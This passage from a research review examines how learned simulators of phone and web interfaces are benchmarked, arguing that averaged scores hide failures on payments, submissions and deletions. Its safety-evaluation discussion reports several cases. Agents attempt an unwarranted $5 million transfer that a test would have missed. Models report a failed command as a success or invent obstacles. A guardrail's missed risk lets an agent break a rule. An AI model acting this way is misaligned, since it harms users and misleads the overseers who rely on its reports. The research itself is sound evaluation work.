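Before the recovered or true state reaches the simulator, a fixed program works out what that state implies for the next screen. If a timer has five minutes left and the action is to wait for six, the program determines that the timer has gone off and instructs the simulator to draw a notification with the words "Clock", "Time's up" and "Stop". For a deleted file, the instruction is to show "No matches in Downloads" and no result below it. The simulator mostly has to draw a page whose important content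 the program has already determined, so it would go too far to conclude that simulators predict well when given the hidden state.

*The GUI Is Not the State* tests how much this help matters by adding it in stages. The figures are again PairCorrect scores. Each family had its own state-recovery model, which supplied the state and stayed the same at every stage.

| What the simulator receives | Files, Code2World | Files, gWorld | Timers, Code2World | Timers, gWorld |
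|---|---|---|---|---|
| The recovered state | 1% | 12.5% | 0% | 0% |
| The state and the result it implies | 4% | 14.5% | 0% | 0% |
| The state, the result and a layout for the screen | 26% | 40.5% | 0.5% | 22.5% |
| Complete instructions in the simulator's own format | 78.5% | 85.5% | 84% | 88.5% |

When the input gave the state but not the result, Code2World got both file searches right in only 1% of pairs. It did hardly any better when the input also stated the result, so part of the problem may be that the simulators had never learned to use this kind of input. The experiment can't distinguish this from an inability to infer the result from the state.

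*EnvSimBench* (2026) describes a similar failure in general-purpose language models, which it tests on predicting the results of software commands instead of screens. One command marks a task as completed. Although the prompt states that the task is in progress, DeepSeek-V3.2 predicted that nothing would change. The paper's likely explanation is that the model had learned that task managers often reject a second attempt to complete the same task. Two other models also got this case wrong, each predicting a different obstacle that did not exist. A simulator can therefore wrongly predict a refusal even when its prompt contains the correct state.

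A few rules are enough to work out what happens with files and timers. A bank's decision about a payment may depend on limits, fraud checks and pending transactions, and an outsider can't simply write those rules down. Because those rules are a large part of what a learned simulator would have to learn, the scores of 80% or more give little reason to expect similar success with payments.

The researchers also gave the recovered state to agents that used Code2World to preview actions on AndroidWorld's 116 tasks. With it, GPT-5.4 completed 70 tasks instead of 68, and Qwen3-VL-8B completed 55 instead of 52. The researchers report relative gains of 66% and 75%, but only because they divide the extra tasks by the three or four that the simulator had added on its own. The kind of task is more persuasive than the number. Qwen's three extra successes were deleting a file, moving a file and saving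 a copy of a receipt, and it still completed every task it had completed without the recovered state.

### From phone apps to websites

Both benchmarks use phone apps, and Fu and colleagues name websites and desktop programs as the next step. The divergence argument doesn't depend on the device, so it also applies to web simulators that receive no history, such as Chae and colleagues' simulator and the one in *DynaWeb* (2026), whose input is the current accessibility tree and the action. The web could differ from phone apps in how often the page hides something that matters, since some sites show a balance or a cart count on every page while others hide almost everything.

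WebWorld receives the history, and Xiao and colleagues test it on long sessions, giving it everything that happened over more than ten steps. However, they choose the sessions by length, and a long session may end with a step that depends only on the last page, such as opening a menu. A good score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the simulator used information from an early step, such as step two. The test also doesn't pair the session with another in which that early step went differently.

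The hidden states in StateAliasBench are also unusually easy to infer, because the agent's own visible actions create all the differences between the two sessions. On a website, the cause of a hidden difference may lie outside the session, as with the pending card purchase in the bank example. A simulator that assigned sensible probabilities in such a case would get no credit for it under PairCorrect.

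State may also be harder to recover in unfamiliar apps and websites. The small model's records were exactly right in 85% of sessions with longer histories, but in only 80% when the researchers changed the apps. The figure was 75.5% for files and 72% for timers. Most websites would be at least as unfamiliar as a different phone app.

Some simulators avoid part of the problem by storing state separately from the screen. *NeuralOS* (2025), a simulator of a desktop computer, has one network that carries an internal state from step to step and another that draws the screen from that state. The internal state lets the simulator use interactions from far in the past, but it is a set of numbers that a tester can't easily interpret.

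*Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) keeps the site's state in a readable database. Fixed rules handle navigation, scrolling and typing, while form submissions, new entries, profile updates and permission changes have to write to the database. A model proposes each write, and a program checks it and keeps the old state if the write is invalid. A tester could then check whether a deleted file is still in the database without waiting for a later screen to show it. Validation may catch a write that breaks the site's rules, but it can't show that the real site would have made the same change.

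## Whether published scores separate consequential actions

The tests of lasting state don't measure how often a simulator correctly predicts what happens when someone presses "Delete". The direct way to measure this is to collect transitions in which people or agents submit, pay, send or delete, score the predictions on those transitions alone, and report the result beside the score for benign navigation.

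The table below shows whether each of thirteen evaluations reports a separate score for consequential actions. Most of them appeared in earlier sections. Koh and colleagues published MWMBench with gWorld. Fu and colleagues list MobileWorldBench and GEBench among the predecessors of GUI-CC. MobileWorldBench tests written predictions about phone screens, and GEBench tests generated images of phone and desktop screens. "Not established" means that the available descriptions are not enough to tell whether an evaluation reports such a score.

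| Evaluation | Source of the test data | Grouping of the main results | Do consequential actions occur? | Separate score? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-choice test, Chae and colleagues | People carrying out 100 WebArena instructions | Model | Yes, but not counted | No |
| WebEvolver, Fang and colleagues | Sessions recorded by an agent | Measure, rollout length | Not established | No |
| UI-Simulator, Wang and colleagues | Simulated web and Android sessions | Rating question, platform, use of retrieval | Not established | No |
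| ViMo | Existing phone datasets | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| MobileWorldBench | Phone screens | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| MWMBench, Koh and colleagues | Recorded phone transitions | Simulator, judge | Not established | No |
| Code2World | Recorded phone transitions | Measure, familiar or new devices and apps | Not established | No |
| Computer-Using World Model, Guan and colleagues | Successful sessions in Word, Excel and PowerPoint | Simulator version, agent | Probably, as edits to documents, but not counted | No |
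| GEBench | Scripted phone and desktop tasks | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| WebWorld-Bench, Xiao and colleagues | The same pipeline as the training data | Format, session length, size of change, tabs | Payments largely excluded; others probably present, but not counted | No |
| Predicted-state matching, *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* | Agent sessions on WebArena | Model, site | Probably, but not counted | No |
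| GUI-CC, Fu and colleagues | 500 recorded phone sessions and 200 tasks for an agent | Output type, use of history, measure | Yes, as saved changes, but not counted | No |
| StateAliasBench, *The GUI Is Not the State* | 800 pairs of sessions in Android apps | Type of hidden state, extra information | Yes, before the scored step; the template descriptions allow a count | No |

Ten of the thirteen evaluations group their main results in other ways. The entries for ViMo, MobileWorldBench and GEBench are based on short descriptions in later papers, which could easily leave out a breakdown by kind of action. Xiao and colleagues list ViMo's measures as visual similarity, instruction accuracy, functional availability and user studies. Fu and colleagues give the output format of the other two benchmarks and whether they cover several steps. Evaluations outside these thirteen may also report a breakdown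 by kind of action.

### Scores for each site or app

Scores for each site might be a rough substitute, since people go to some sites to read and to others to change things. *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* reports its matching accuracy for each of the five WebArena sites. An agent mostly searches and asks for directions on the map site, while the content management system is for editing records. If consequential actions were harder to predict, simulators should do better on the map than on the content management system.

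The numbers of test pairs per site in the table are inferred from the published percentages. They are consistent with every percentage, and weighting the sites by them gives the published overall scores.

| Site | Test pairs | Qwen3-8B trained by predicted-state matching | WebDreamer-7B | WebWorld-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | 81 | 77.8% | 72.8% | 79.0% |
| Content management system | 182 | 77.5% | 70.8% | 67.6% |
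| Forum | 197 | 79.7% | 75.6% | 77.7% |
| Code hosting | 200 | 82.5% | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Map | 215 | 84.2% | 76.7% | 77.2% |

The two simulators that write prose do best on the map and worst on the content management system, as expected if changes to records are harder to predict. But the gaps are only six or seven points, and with about 200 pairs per site, they could be due to chance. They could also come from differences in the length and layout of the sites' pages.

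WebWorld's results vary much more. It scores 79.0% on the shop but only 54.0% on the code-hosting site, where guessing would give 50%. Its overall accuracy of 70.2% was therefore a poor guide to its performance on one of only five sites. This is a reason to doubt that a simulator that predicts pages well in general will also predict submissions well, and so a reason to score submissions separately.

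We can't tell whether consequential actions caused the failures on the code-hosting site, because each site's score combines actions that only read, such as opening a list of files, with actions that change something, such as deleting a project. Someone would have to label the 200 pairs by type of action to separate the two.

GUI-CC could offer a similar breakdown. The apps in its agent tasks fall into six categories: communication, travel and navigation, shopping and delivery, finance, media and entertainment, and system tools. Fu and colleagues average the scores across all six. A separate finance score would be useful, but it would still combine checking a balance with sending a payment.

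### The nine dimensions of WebWorld-Bench

WebWorld-Bench divides its results into nine test dimensions, a finer division than in most of these evaluations. The table gives the Factuality Score for three of the models tested, which is GPT-4o's rating of whether a prediction shows the action's main effect.

| Dimension | What sets it apart | WebWorld-14B | Claude Opus 4.1 | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
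| Long-horizon consistency | Sessions of more than ten steps | 76.1 | 82.9 | 41.4 |
| Base semantics | Large changes to the page | 74.0 | 72.1 | 18.5 |
| Fine-grained sensitivity | Small changes, such as an opened dropdown | 87.7 | 79.4 | 60.4 |
| Multi-tab | Several pages or tabs | 79.8 | 79.3 | 34.0 |
| XML | Output format | 73.3 | 76.4 | 16.8 |
| HTML | Output format | 62.7 | 68.8 | 11.5 |
| Markdown | Output format | 71.4 | 77.5 | 19.8 |
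| Playwright | Output format, from a browser-automation tool | 73.2 | 75.5 | 11.2 |
| Natural language | A description of what changes | 38.1 | 29.4 | 28.8 |

The headline figure is the plain average of the nine scores. Five of them concern the format in which the simulator writes its prediction, so format makes up 56% of the weight. This suits a paper meant to show that one model can replace several narrower ones, but comparing XML with Markdown doesn't show users whether the simulator predicts payments correctly.

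When scores are divided by size of change, all three models do better on small changes than on large ones, by 42 points for Qwen3-8B. But the size of a change is also a poor guide to its consequences. Deleting a file may remove one row from a list, and switching on automatic renewal may alter one checkbox, while opening a news article replaces the whole page. Consequential actions could therefore fall into either group, alongside many harmless ones.

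Xiao and colleagues found the small changes by having a language model filter for actions such as toggling a checkbox or expanding a dropdown menu. They could have filtered for submissions and deletions in the same way. A person would need to check the labels, since language models often assigned WebGuard's actions to the wrong tier. Checking them all looks feasible. Most Web Turing Scores are whole percentages, which suggests about 100 transitions per dimension and 900 in total, and human annotators labelled more than five times as many actions for WebGuard.

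### What the action tally can show

Xiao and colleagues also count the actions in their data by input type. Clicks on page elements make up 77.29%, direct visits to an address 10.06%, filling in text fields 5.12%, choosing from a dropdown 0.96%, scrolling 0.88%, and pressing a key 0.55%. Another 1.34% are messages that the agent sends to its own user rather than through the website. Xiao and colleagues don't say whether these figures cover the training data, the test data or both.

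As the bank example showed, a click can do almost anything, so the tally hardly limits how many actions could be consequential. Clicks, including those made by screen position, and key presses make up about 78% of the total. The share of consequential actions could be anywhere from almost nothing to somewhat above 78%.

The ratio of clicks to fills is slightly more informative. Agents and crawlers clicked about fifteen times for each text field they filled in. An order, message or application normally requires at least one filled field, and some of the fields in the data were surely search boxes, so submissions that require typing are probably a small part of the data. Deleting an item, following another user or adding a product to a cart may take only a click, so the number of fills can't be used to estimate how common those actions are.

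The same problem affects other tests that record input types. Code2World's judge classifies what happened between two screens by action type, and GUI-CC's recorded sessions use taps, long presses, scrolls and the home and back buttons. Both put a tap on "Send" in the same category as a tap on "Help".

### What WebWorld's collection rules kept out

The rules for collecting WebWorld's data give better evidence of what the test set contains. Xiao and colleagues gathered most of their browsing sessions with random crawlers, language-model agents that explore freely, and agents that carry out assigned tasks. They generated the test set through the same pipeline and kept it separate from the training data, so anything the pipeline excludes is likely to be missing from both.

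The exploring agents worked under four different prompts, and the prohibitions varied.

| Prompt | What it encourages | What it forbids |
|---|---|---|
| Self-proposed task | Inventing a realistic goal and pursuing it | High-risk or privacy-sensitive operations, with payments as the example |
| Long-horizon dependency | Steps that depend on earlier ones, such as a three-step form or adding a chosen size to the cart | Nothing stated |
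| Composite interaction | Tasks that combine typing, selecting and clicking | Payments, real sensitive personal information and high-risk privacy actions |
| Curiosity | Visiting as many menus, sections and features as possible | Submitting forms, posting, paying, deleting, registering and logging in |

Under the curiosity prompt, the agent has to avoid nearly everything that would count as consequential. But under the long-horizon prompt, filling in a three-step form is worth far more than clicking three unrelated headlines, and the prompt does not ban submitting the form. So WebWorld's developers did not exclude all form submissions. Three of the four prompts ban payments, and only one bans posts and deletions by name.

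These prompts also applied to only a small part of the collection. The exploring agents produced 38,356 sessions, or 9% of the 425,868 from the three methods, although their sessions were longer and made up about a quarter of the data by size. (The advertised total of more than a million trajectories includes about 548,000 items from a category covering chat, question answering and descriptions of page changes.) The paper doesn't report how many sessions each prompt produced.

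The random crawlers contributed 293,511 sessions, or 69%. Each crawler took three to ten steps, picking at random from the actions available on the page, including clicking buttons and filling in forms. The crawlers followed no prompt, and Xiao and colleagues describe no separate ban on submissions for them. The safety filters screened for unsafe words and unsuitable sites, not for risky actions. Some crawlers probably signed up for a newsletter or sent a contact form. Others must have submitted nonsense and received an error, which would have given the simulator useful examples of rejected submissions. But a crawler is unlikely to have completed a purchase in so few random steps.

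The remaining 94,001 sessions, or 22%, came from agents with set tasks, and the paper's example is booking a flight. These sessions are the best reason to think that the data include consequential actions, but it is unclear how far the bookings went. A booking on a live site normally ends with a payment, so the agents either stopped earlier or used practice sites. In their breakdown of the data, Xiao and colleagues attribute these sessions to synthetic benchmarks and don't mark them as coming from real websites, which suggests practice sites. In the main text, they write only that agents carried out the tasks "on the corresponding websites". They kept only the successful runs, so a booking that the site refused would probably be missing.

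Xiao and colleagues state that their data come only from publicly accessible pages. This restriction affects consequential actions more than ordinary browsing, because people transfer money, delete files and change permissions mostly on pages that require a login, which a crawler without an account can't reach.

The other rule removes transitions with no observable change. For links and menus, this removes little except noise. But a site can correctly handle other actions without changing the page, as when it saves a new preference without displaying anything or ignores a second click on "Pay" to prevent a duplicate payment. The rule therefore excludes both cases from the simulator's training and test data.

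Together, the rules make payments rare or absent in WebWorld-Bench. The benchmark probably includes form submissions, additions to carts and some bookings, but nobody has published a count. WebWorld-14B's long-horizon score of 76.1 and overall average of 70.7 may therefore each cover a few dozen consequential actions or hardly any.

### Why developers leave these actions out

Xiao and colleagues give the danger of irreversible actions as a reason for simulation, and the same danger explains the bans. Their pipeline drew on hundreds of thousands of web addresses. If agents had placed orders or posted messages on live sites at that scale, strangers would have had to deal with the results. Privacy is also a concern, since the researchers did not automatically remove personal information from what they collected. Data from logged-in accounts could have exposed someone's messages or bank balance.

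*Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* also restricted its experiments to benchmark sites and took no actions on real users' accounts.

Developers want agents to practise consequential actions in simulation, but because of these precautions, the simulator has to learn those actions from data that the developers collected while trying to avoid at least some of them. Xiao and colleagues recommend additional safety checks before anyone uses agents trained on WebWorld in high-stakes settings.

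Safety explains why examples from live sites are scarce, but not why tests on WebArena lack a separate score for consequential actions. WebArena's shop and forum are copies run by researchers, so agents can place orders and publish posts without spending real money or reaching real users. Chae and colleagues mention posting articles on the forum as an example of what agents do there. Their two-choice test and predicted-state matching test both use WebArena data, but neither has a separate score for such actions.

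The research questions better explain why these two papers average over all actions. Chae and colleagues wanted to know whether language models could predict the results of actions at all. *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* is about helping an agent choose between actions, so any visible difference between two outcomes is useful, whether it involves a menu or an order. The average is reasonable for those purposes, but it becomes a problem when someone reads it as evidence that the simulator is accurate for purchases, which neither paper claims.

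Some filters meant for other purposes may also remove consequential outcomes. To clean the recorded sessions for GUI-CC, Fu and colleagues had GPT-5.5 check whether each screen could plausibly follow from the recorded action, and they discarded the whole session if one step failed. This check catches recording errors, such as a tap on a search bar that leads straight to results without any typing, but it could also discard sessions in which the app refused an action for a reason not shown on the screen. Fu and colleagues also kept only sessions that ended in success, which removes more of the cases where an app refused an action and the user gave up.

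### Existing labels that come close

Some benchmarks already contain labels that would make it easier to score consequential actions separately. Each milestone in GUI-CC's agent tasks has a type, and the types cover intermediate progress, the persistence of a change after the agent moves elsewhere, and final success. Fu and colleagues combine the milestones into one progress score. A score for the persistence milestones alone would show how often a simulator kept the changes that mattered to the task, although these may include a search filter as well as a saved contact.

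They also had GPT-5.5 estimate how many steps in each recorded session were "strongly state-dependent", meaning that the correct action relied on information from several earlier screens. They used these estimates to choose sessions but report no separate score for those steps. Such a score would measure memory rather than consequences. It would include a step that only reads back a name from three screens earlier, and it could miss the deletion of a file on the current screen, which has a lasting effect but may require no memory.

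*The GUI Is Not the State* comes closest to reporting a separate score for deletions. In 93 of its 200 pairs about files, only one of the two sessions deletes the file or a copy of it, but the main results combine these pairs with those about moving and copying. When Code2World received the state recovered from the history, it got 80% of the file pairs right and failed on 40. Its score on the deletion pairs could therefore be anywhere from 57%, if all 40 failures involved deletions, to 100%, if none did. A table with one row per template would provide the deletion score without new experiments, though that score would still measure only predictions of the search or folder view that follows a deletion.

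WebWorld also comes close to scoring consequential actions separately in its tests outside the web. Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned their model on other environments and tested it on each, using the average of the Factuality Score and the Web Turing Score on a scale from 0 to 1. After training on 3,000 samples, the model scored 0.719 on desktop interfaces, 0.522 on games, 0.471 on code, and 0.292 on API services, which are programs that other software calls directly. The test set for API services consists of 538 database interactions, so it is the closest to the server records that consequential web actions change.

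The low score doesn't show that the model predicts changes to records badly, because it combines commands that only read a table with commands that add, alter or delete rows. A simulator that has never seen a table can't predict its contents. The first word of a database command usually shows whether it reads or writes, so separate scores would be much easier to produce here than for websites, where a button's label may not show whether a click changes anything.

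## How much an average score can hide

When a paper reports only an average, it is tempting to assume that the figure holds about equally for links, menus and payments. Let $p$ be the share of consequential actions in a test, $b$ the simulator's average score on benign navigation, and $c$ its average score on consequential actions. The overall average is then:

$$A = (1-p)\,b + p\,c$$

The formula works for any score averaged over transitions, whether a program or a judge model assigns it. As an illustration, suppose that 2% of the actions are consequential and that the simulator scores 72% on benign navigation but only 20% on consequential actions:

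$$A = 0.98 \times 0.72 + 0.02 \times 0.20 \approx 0.71$$

If the simulator had scored 72% on both consequential and other actions, its average would have been 72%. Failing on most of the consequential actions lowers the average by one point, to 71%. In a test of about 900 transitions, roughly the size of WebWorld-Bench, chance alone moves an average of 71% by about 1.5 points.

The calculation also works in reverse. The table shows illustrative pairs of scores that all produce an average of 71% when $p$ is 0.02.

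| Score on consequential actions, $c$ | Score on benign navigation, $b$ | Average, $A$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 72.4% | 71% |
| 20% | 72.0% | 71% |
| 71% | 71.0% | 71% |
| 100% | 70.4% | 71% |

An average of 71% is therefore compatible with any value of $c$, including zero, unless $p$ is greater than $1-A$, which here is 29%. Even if consequential actions were as common as the 22% that WebGuard's annotators rated high-risk, $c$ could be zero. With $p$ at 0.02, a simulator that averages 99% could still get half of the consequential actions wrong.

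Averages can also rank simulators in the wrong order. Suppose one scores 72% on benign navigation and 20% on consequential actions, while another scores 70% and 95%. Their averages are 71.0% and 70.5%, so the simulator that fails on most consequential actions ranks higher.

Consequential actions can be important to users even when $p$ is small. If buying a ticket takes 20 steps and only the last one is a payment, payments make up 5% of the steps, but every purchase depends on one.

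### How many cases a separate score needs

Scoring consequential actions separately prevents the average from hiding errors on them, but a test that draws transitions at random will contain few such actions. With $p$ at 0.02, a sample of 900 transitions would include about 18 consequential ones.

How many cases are enough depends on the claim. To show that a simulator is very reliable, a tester needs a long run without errors. If the true error rate is $e$, the chance of seeing no errors in $n$ independent cases is $(1-e)^n$. For an error rate of 1%, that chance falls to 5% when

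$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298$$

If a tester checks about 300 consequential actions and finds no errors, they can say with 95% confidence that the simulator's error rate on such actions is below about 1%. If they find one error, they need 473 cases in total to support the same claim. If consequential actions make up 2% of all actions, finding 300 of them by random sampling would take about 15,000 transitions.

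Detecting a large gap takes far fewer cases. If a simulator scores 20% on 50 consequential actions, the margin of error is about 11 points either way, which is small enough to distinguish that simulator from one that scores 72%. These calculations assume that the cases are independent. Three hundred clicks on the same shop's order button would mostly show how well the simulator predicts that shop's responses.

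### Whether the gap is real

The arithmetic shows what an average could hide, but it isn't evidence that simulators do worse on consequential actions. The closest thing to a direct comparison is *EnvSimBench*, which uses 400 commands from 167 small software environments, such as a system for managing mutual funds. A language model receives the complete current state, the command and the code that carries it out, then predicts the reply and every change to the state. A program checks whether the predicted state matches the real one exactly.

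One hundred of the commands do not change the state, either because they only read it or because they fail. The other 300 each change between 1 and 12 fields. All seven models matched the state on at least 99% of the commands that changed nothing, but on only 10% to 23% of those that changed something. The last column of the table shows what the average would be for four of the models if only 2% of the commands had changed the state.

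| Model | State match, no change | State match, change | Published average | Average with $p = 0.02$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 100% | 23.0% | 42.3% | 98.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 22.7% | 42.0% | 98.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 17.3% | 37.8% | 97.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100% | 10.0% | 32.5% | 98.2% |

If few of the commands changed state, models that get more than three-quarters of the state changes wrong would still average above 97%. DeepSeek-V3.2 would also overtake Claude Sonnet 4.6 because Claude made one error on the commands that changed nothing, even though Claude predicted 22 more of the 300 state changes correctly.

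However, the raw gap exaggerates the difference in skill. A program that always predicted "no change" would score 100% on the commands that leave the state alone, so near-perfect scores on those commands are weak evidence of skill. Exact match is also strict, because one wrong field out of twelve counts as a complete failure, and some commands record the time at which they run, which no model can predict. When only one field changed, the models matched the state 36% to 72% of the time, which is still far below 99% but much better than the overall figures suggest.

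It is hard to say how large the gap would be on websites. A web simulator has no access to the site's code or full state, so its task should be harder. But it has to predict only what appears on the next page, not every field in a database. Many of the commands that change the state are easy to undo, so the result does not show how large the gap is for irreversible actions specifically.

### Predicting risk instead of pages

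Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, studied models meant to predict the harm an agent might do. At each step of a recorded session, the model receives the history, the agent's proposed action and some safety rules, and predicts whether a particular step will break a rule and, if so, which one.

The researchers tested seven prediction models, five of them on digital office tasks and five on household tasks in a simulated home. They varied three things:

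- **How far ahead the model looked.** It judged the proposed action or one of the next five in the office tasks, and the proposed action or one of the next two in the household tasks.
- **Which rules it received.** These were either the full rules for the task or rules extracted from a set of training examples. In the household tasks, a third option was general safety advice.
- **How it made the prediction.** It either judged the chosen step directly or first predicted the steps leading up to it.

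Accuracy in this study is the weighted average $(1-p)b + pc$, where $p$ is the share of steps that break a rule, $b$ is the share of safe steps that the model correctly calls safe, and $c$ is its recall, the share of violations that it catches. For example, if 5 steps in 100 break a rule, a model that calls every step safe is 95% accurate but catches none of the violations.

Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern in less extreme form. Models could keep fairly high accuracy while missing many risky steps, and recall often fell when they had to look beyond the proposed action. When Qwen3.5-27B had the full rules and looked as far ahead as the test allowed in the office tasks, predicting the intermediate steps gave it higher accuracy but lower recall than judging directly. The paper presents these results in graphs without a table of values, so the size of the shortfall is hard to state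 exactly.

The study does compare risky steps with safe ones under the same conditions, but it defines a risky step as one that breaks a rule. An authorised payment therefore counts as safe, while opening a file that the agent has no right to see counts as risky. The models also give a verdict rather than predict a page. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026), which describes the guardrail that Zhao and colleagues took as their model, argues that predicting a state isn't the same as predicting its risk, because predicting risk also requires judging the outcome against a safety policy. The study is therefore good evidence that accuracy can hide missed risks, but it can't provide a value of $c$ for web simulators.

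### Optimism can hide inside a separate score

WebWorld's optimism would affect consequential actions most directly, because a site can reject a payment but rarely fails to open a menu. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge this optimism but don't report how often it occurs or whether it is worse for submissions than for ordinary clicks, so a gap between the two is plausible but they haven't measured it.

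Even a separate score for consequential actions could miss this bias, because that score is itself an average. Let $r$ be the share of consequential actions that the site refuses, $s$ the simulator's score when the site accepts, and $f$ its score when the site refuses:

$$c = (1-r)\,s + r\,f$$

With the 10% refusal rate from the earlier example, a simulator that gets 95% of accepted submissions right but never predicts a refusal still scores 85.5% on consequential actions. In the overall average, with $p$ at 0.02, predicting every refusal instead of none raises the score by only 0.2 points.

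*MiraBench* (2026), which tests video models that simulate robots, reports an example of the same bias. Given a prompt stating that a robot fails to lift a milk carton, the model Wan2.2 produced a video in which the robot lifts it. *MiraBench* attributes this to the model having seen mostly successful attempts in training. WebWorld's optimism may have a similar cause, but a robot video is weak evidence about web pages.

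*EnvSimBench* provides some contrary evidence. It includes 20 commands that fail, and all seven models correctly predicted that none of them would change the state. But the models had the code and the full state, so they could work out why a command would fail, which a web simulator often can't. With only 20 cases, the true error rate could also still be as high as 14%. And for one failed command, Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly predicted that the state wouldn't change, but it replied that the workout had been scheduled successfully.

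### Confirmation pages may be easier to predict

Simulators could plausibly do *better* on consequential actions. Most order confirmations have a thank-you message, a reference number and a summary of what the customer just entered, while a link to a news site can lead to almost anything. If confirmations are this formulaic, $c$ could be higher than $b$, and an average would understate how well a simulator predicts the results of payments.

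The replies in *EnvSimBench* give this argument some support. A command that changes something often returns a short confirmation that the update succeeded, while a command that reads data may have to return the data itself. The table shows how often each model predicted the reply exactly, with its state predictions for comparison.

| Model | Reply match, no change | Reply match, 1–2 fields changed | State match, 1–2 fields changed |
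|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78% | 96% | 48% |
| GLM-5 | 77% | 94% | 44% |
| GPT-5.4 | 71% | 80% | 40% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 83% | 84% | 46% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 84% | 80% | 22% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 68% | 32% | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66% | 10% | 40% |

Four of the seven models predicted replies more accurately when the command changed one or two fields than when it changed nothing. Much of the poor performance by MiniMax and Claude comes from formatting, since they often wrote the right message without the required structure around it. Across all 300 commands that changed the state, though, only GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 were still more accurate than on commands that changed nothing.

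The replies were easier to predict than the changes behind them. When a command changed three or more fields and the predicted state was wrong, Gemini, GLM-5, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek still gave exactly the right reply in 50% to 64% of cases. An agent that saw only the reply would have had no sign of the error. A web simulator that has learned what confirmation pages look like could fail in the same way, so formulaic confirmations may raise its next-page score without making it better at predicting consequences.

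### Some errors cost more than others

Even $c$ counts every mistake equally, but the cost of a mistake depends on its type and on how the agent uses the simulator.

| Error | Example | Cost when the agent previews actions | Cost when the agent trains in the simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| False success | The simulator shows a booking as confirmed, but the site would refuse it | The agent wastes a step, or leaves the user without a booking if it doesn't check the real page | The agent learns to stop without checking |
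| Missed side effect | The simulator shows an outbound flight as cancelled, but not that the return flight goes with it | The agent takes an action that it might have avoided, and the user may be unable to undo it | The agent never learns to look for the side effect |
| False failure | The simulator shows an error, but the site would accept the form | The agent avoids a useful action, or clicks a button that it thinks will do nothing | The agent learns to avoid the form, or to submit it again |

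Suppose one simulator produces 50 false failures in 1,000 consequential actions, each costing the user 2 in wasted time. Another misses 10 duplicate payments of 500 each in the same number of actions. The second simulator is more accurate, at 99% compared with 95%, but its errors cost the user 5,000 instead of 100. An average that counts all errors equally would not show this difference in cost.

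Missed side effects are particularly easy to overlook because the main effect is correct. In *EnvSimBench*, a command that verifies a one-time password has to change five fields. Six of the seven models predicted the reply correctly, but none predicted all five changes. One of the five was an unpredictable timestamp, and Qwen3.5 missed only that, so its error would have been harmless. The other five models with the right reply also missed at least one change that was predictable from the code.

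Other side effects appear too late for any next-page test to detect. Chen and colleagues describe an agent that changes a computer's main Python version to get a project running. The next screen can correctly show that the project works, even though the change has broken the package manager and other services that relied on the old version.

Zhao and colleagues describe a case in which the agent noted that submitting a compliance report was "an irreversible formal filing" and consulted the prediction model first. The model predicted no risk, and the agent cited that forecast as a reason to proceed. After it filed the report, the benchmark's evaluator recorded a violation of a rule about access to related cases, so the forecast may have done more harm than no forecast.

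When developers test an agent's safety in a simulated environment, the environment may block a harmful action and so hide that the agent attempted it. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents know when not to act. It uses pairs of nearly identical tasks, one that the agent should carry out and one where it should refuse or ask for clarification. In one task where the agent should not have acted, GPT-OSS 120B, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro all tried to send a $5 million bank transfer. The transfers failed only because the simulated account didn't hold enough money, which Liu and colleagues call "accidental safety".

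A test that checked only the final balance would pass all three agents, because all the money was still there. Liu and colleagues noticed the attempted transfers because they also examine the log of the agents' actions. Their environments are ordinary programs, not learned simulators, and the refusal was correct for that account. But a learned simulator that wrongly predicted a refusal would also hide the agent's behaviour from a balance check, even though a real account with enough money would allow the transfer. For this kind of test, wrongly predicting that an action fails is more dangerous than wrongly predicting that it succeeds, because a predicted success would at least show the 5 million dollars leaving the account.

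## Collecting ground truth for submissions, transfers and deletions

To measure how often a simulator wrongly predicts a success or a refusal, a tester needs records of what real software did when someone pressed "Send" or "Delete". Researchers who build benchmarks for web agents disagree about where to get such records. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ClawBench*, prefer live sites because copies leave out the instability and variety of real ones. *TimeWarp* (2026) argues against live sites because their content changes, so a recorded answer may become wrong, and because their bot defences interfere with automated tests. *WebForge* (2026) cites an earlier finding that 12% of a sample of live-site tasks expired within a year.

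That argument is mostly about scoring agents. Testing a simulator also requires data on the page that followed each action and any lasting change the action made, including cases where the site rejected the action.

| Source of data | Page after the final click | Server records | Reset | Variety of sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live sites, with the final request blocked | Missing | Hidden | None | Large |
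| Copies that researchers host | Recorded | Readable if the copy has a database | Complete | Small |
| A real business platform | Recorded | Readable through a log | Partial | One platform |
| Sites that keep their state in code | Recorded | Readable | Complete | Unlimited, but invented |

### Live sites with the last step blocked

ClawBench has 153 tasks on 144 live platforms, including purchases, bookings and job applications. For each task, a person first completes the workflow and identifies the network request that would commit it, such as the one that places the order. When an agent later triggers a matching request, the software saves its contents and blocks it. Everything before that request runs on the real site. In the human reference runs, the software blocked the right request on every task and never blocked navigation traffic.

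These recordings would be excellent evidence about forms, validation messages and confirmation dialogs. They also show exactly what the agent tried to submit. But the request never reaches the server, so the recordings lack the server's reply, which is the main thing a simulator has to predict at that point. Zhang and colleagues also exclude payments they can't safely intercept, uncontrolled changes to account settings, and workflows with an irreversible step before the last one.

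A tester could let a few requests through, for example by moving small sums between two of their own accounts. That would produce some replies from a real bank, but far fewer than the hundreds a precise score needs, and refusals would be hard to provoke.

### Copies that a tester can reset

*WebArena* (2023) packages each site in a Docker container with its code, database and other dependencies. A tester can delete every post on the forum, read the database, and then start a fresh container from the original image. Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary Perspectives on the Evaluation of LLM-Based AI Agents*, class such copies as semi-real, between synthetic pages and the live web.

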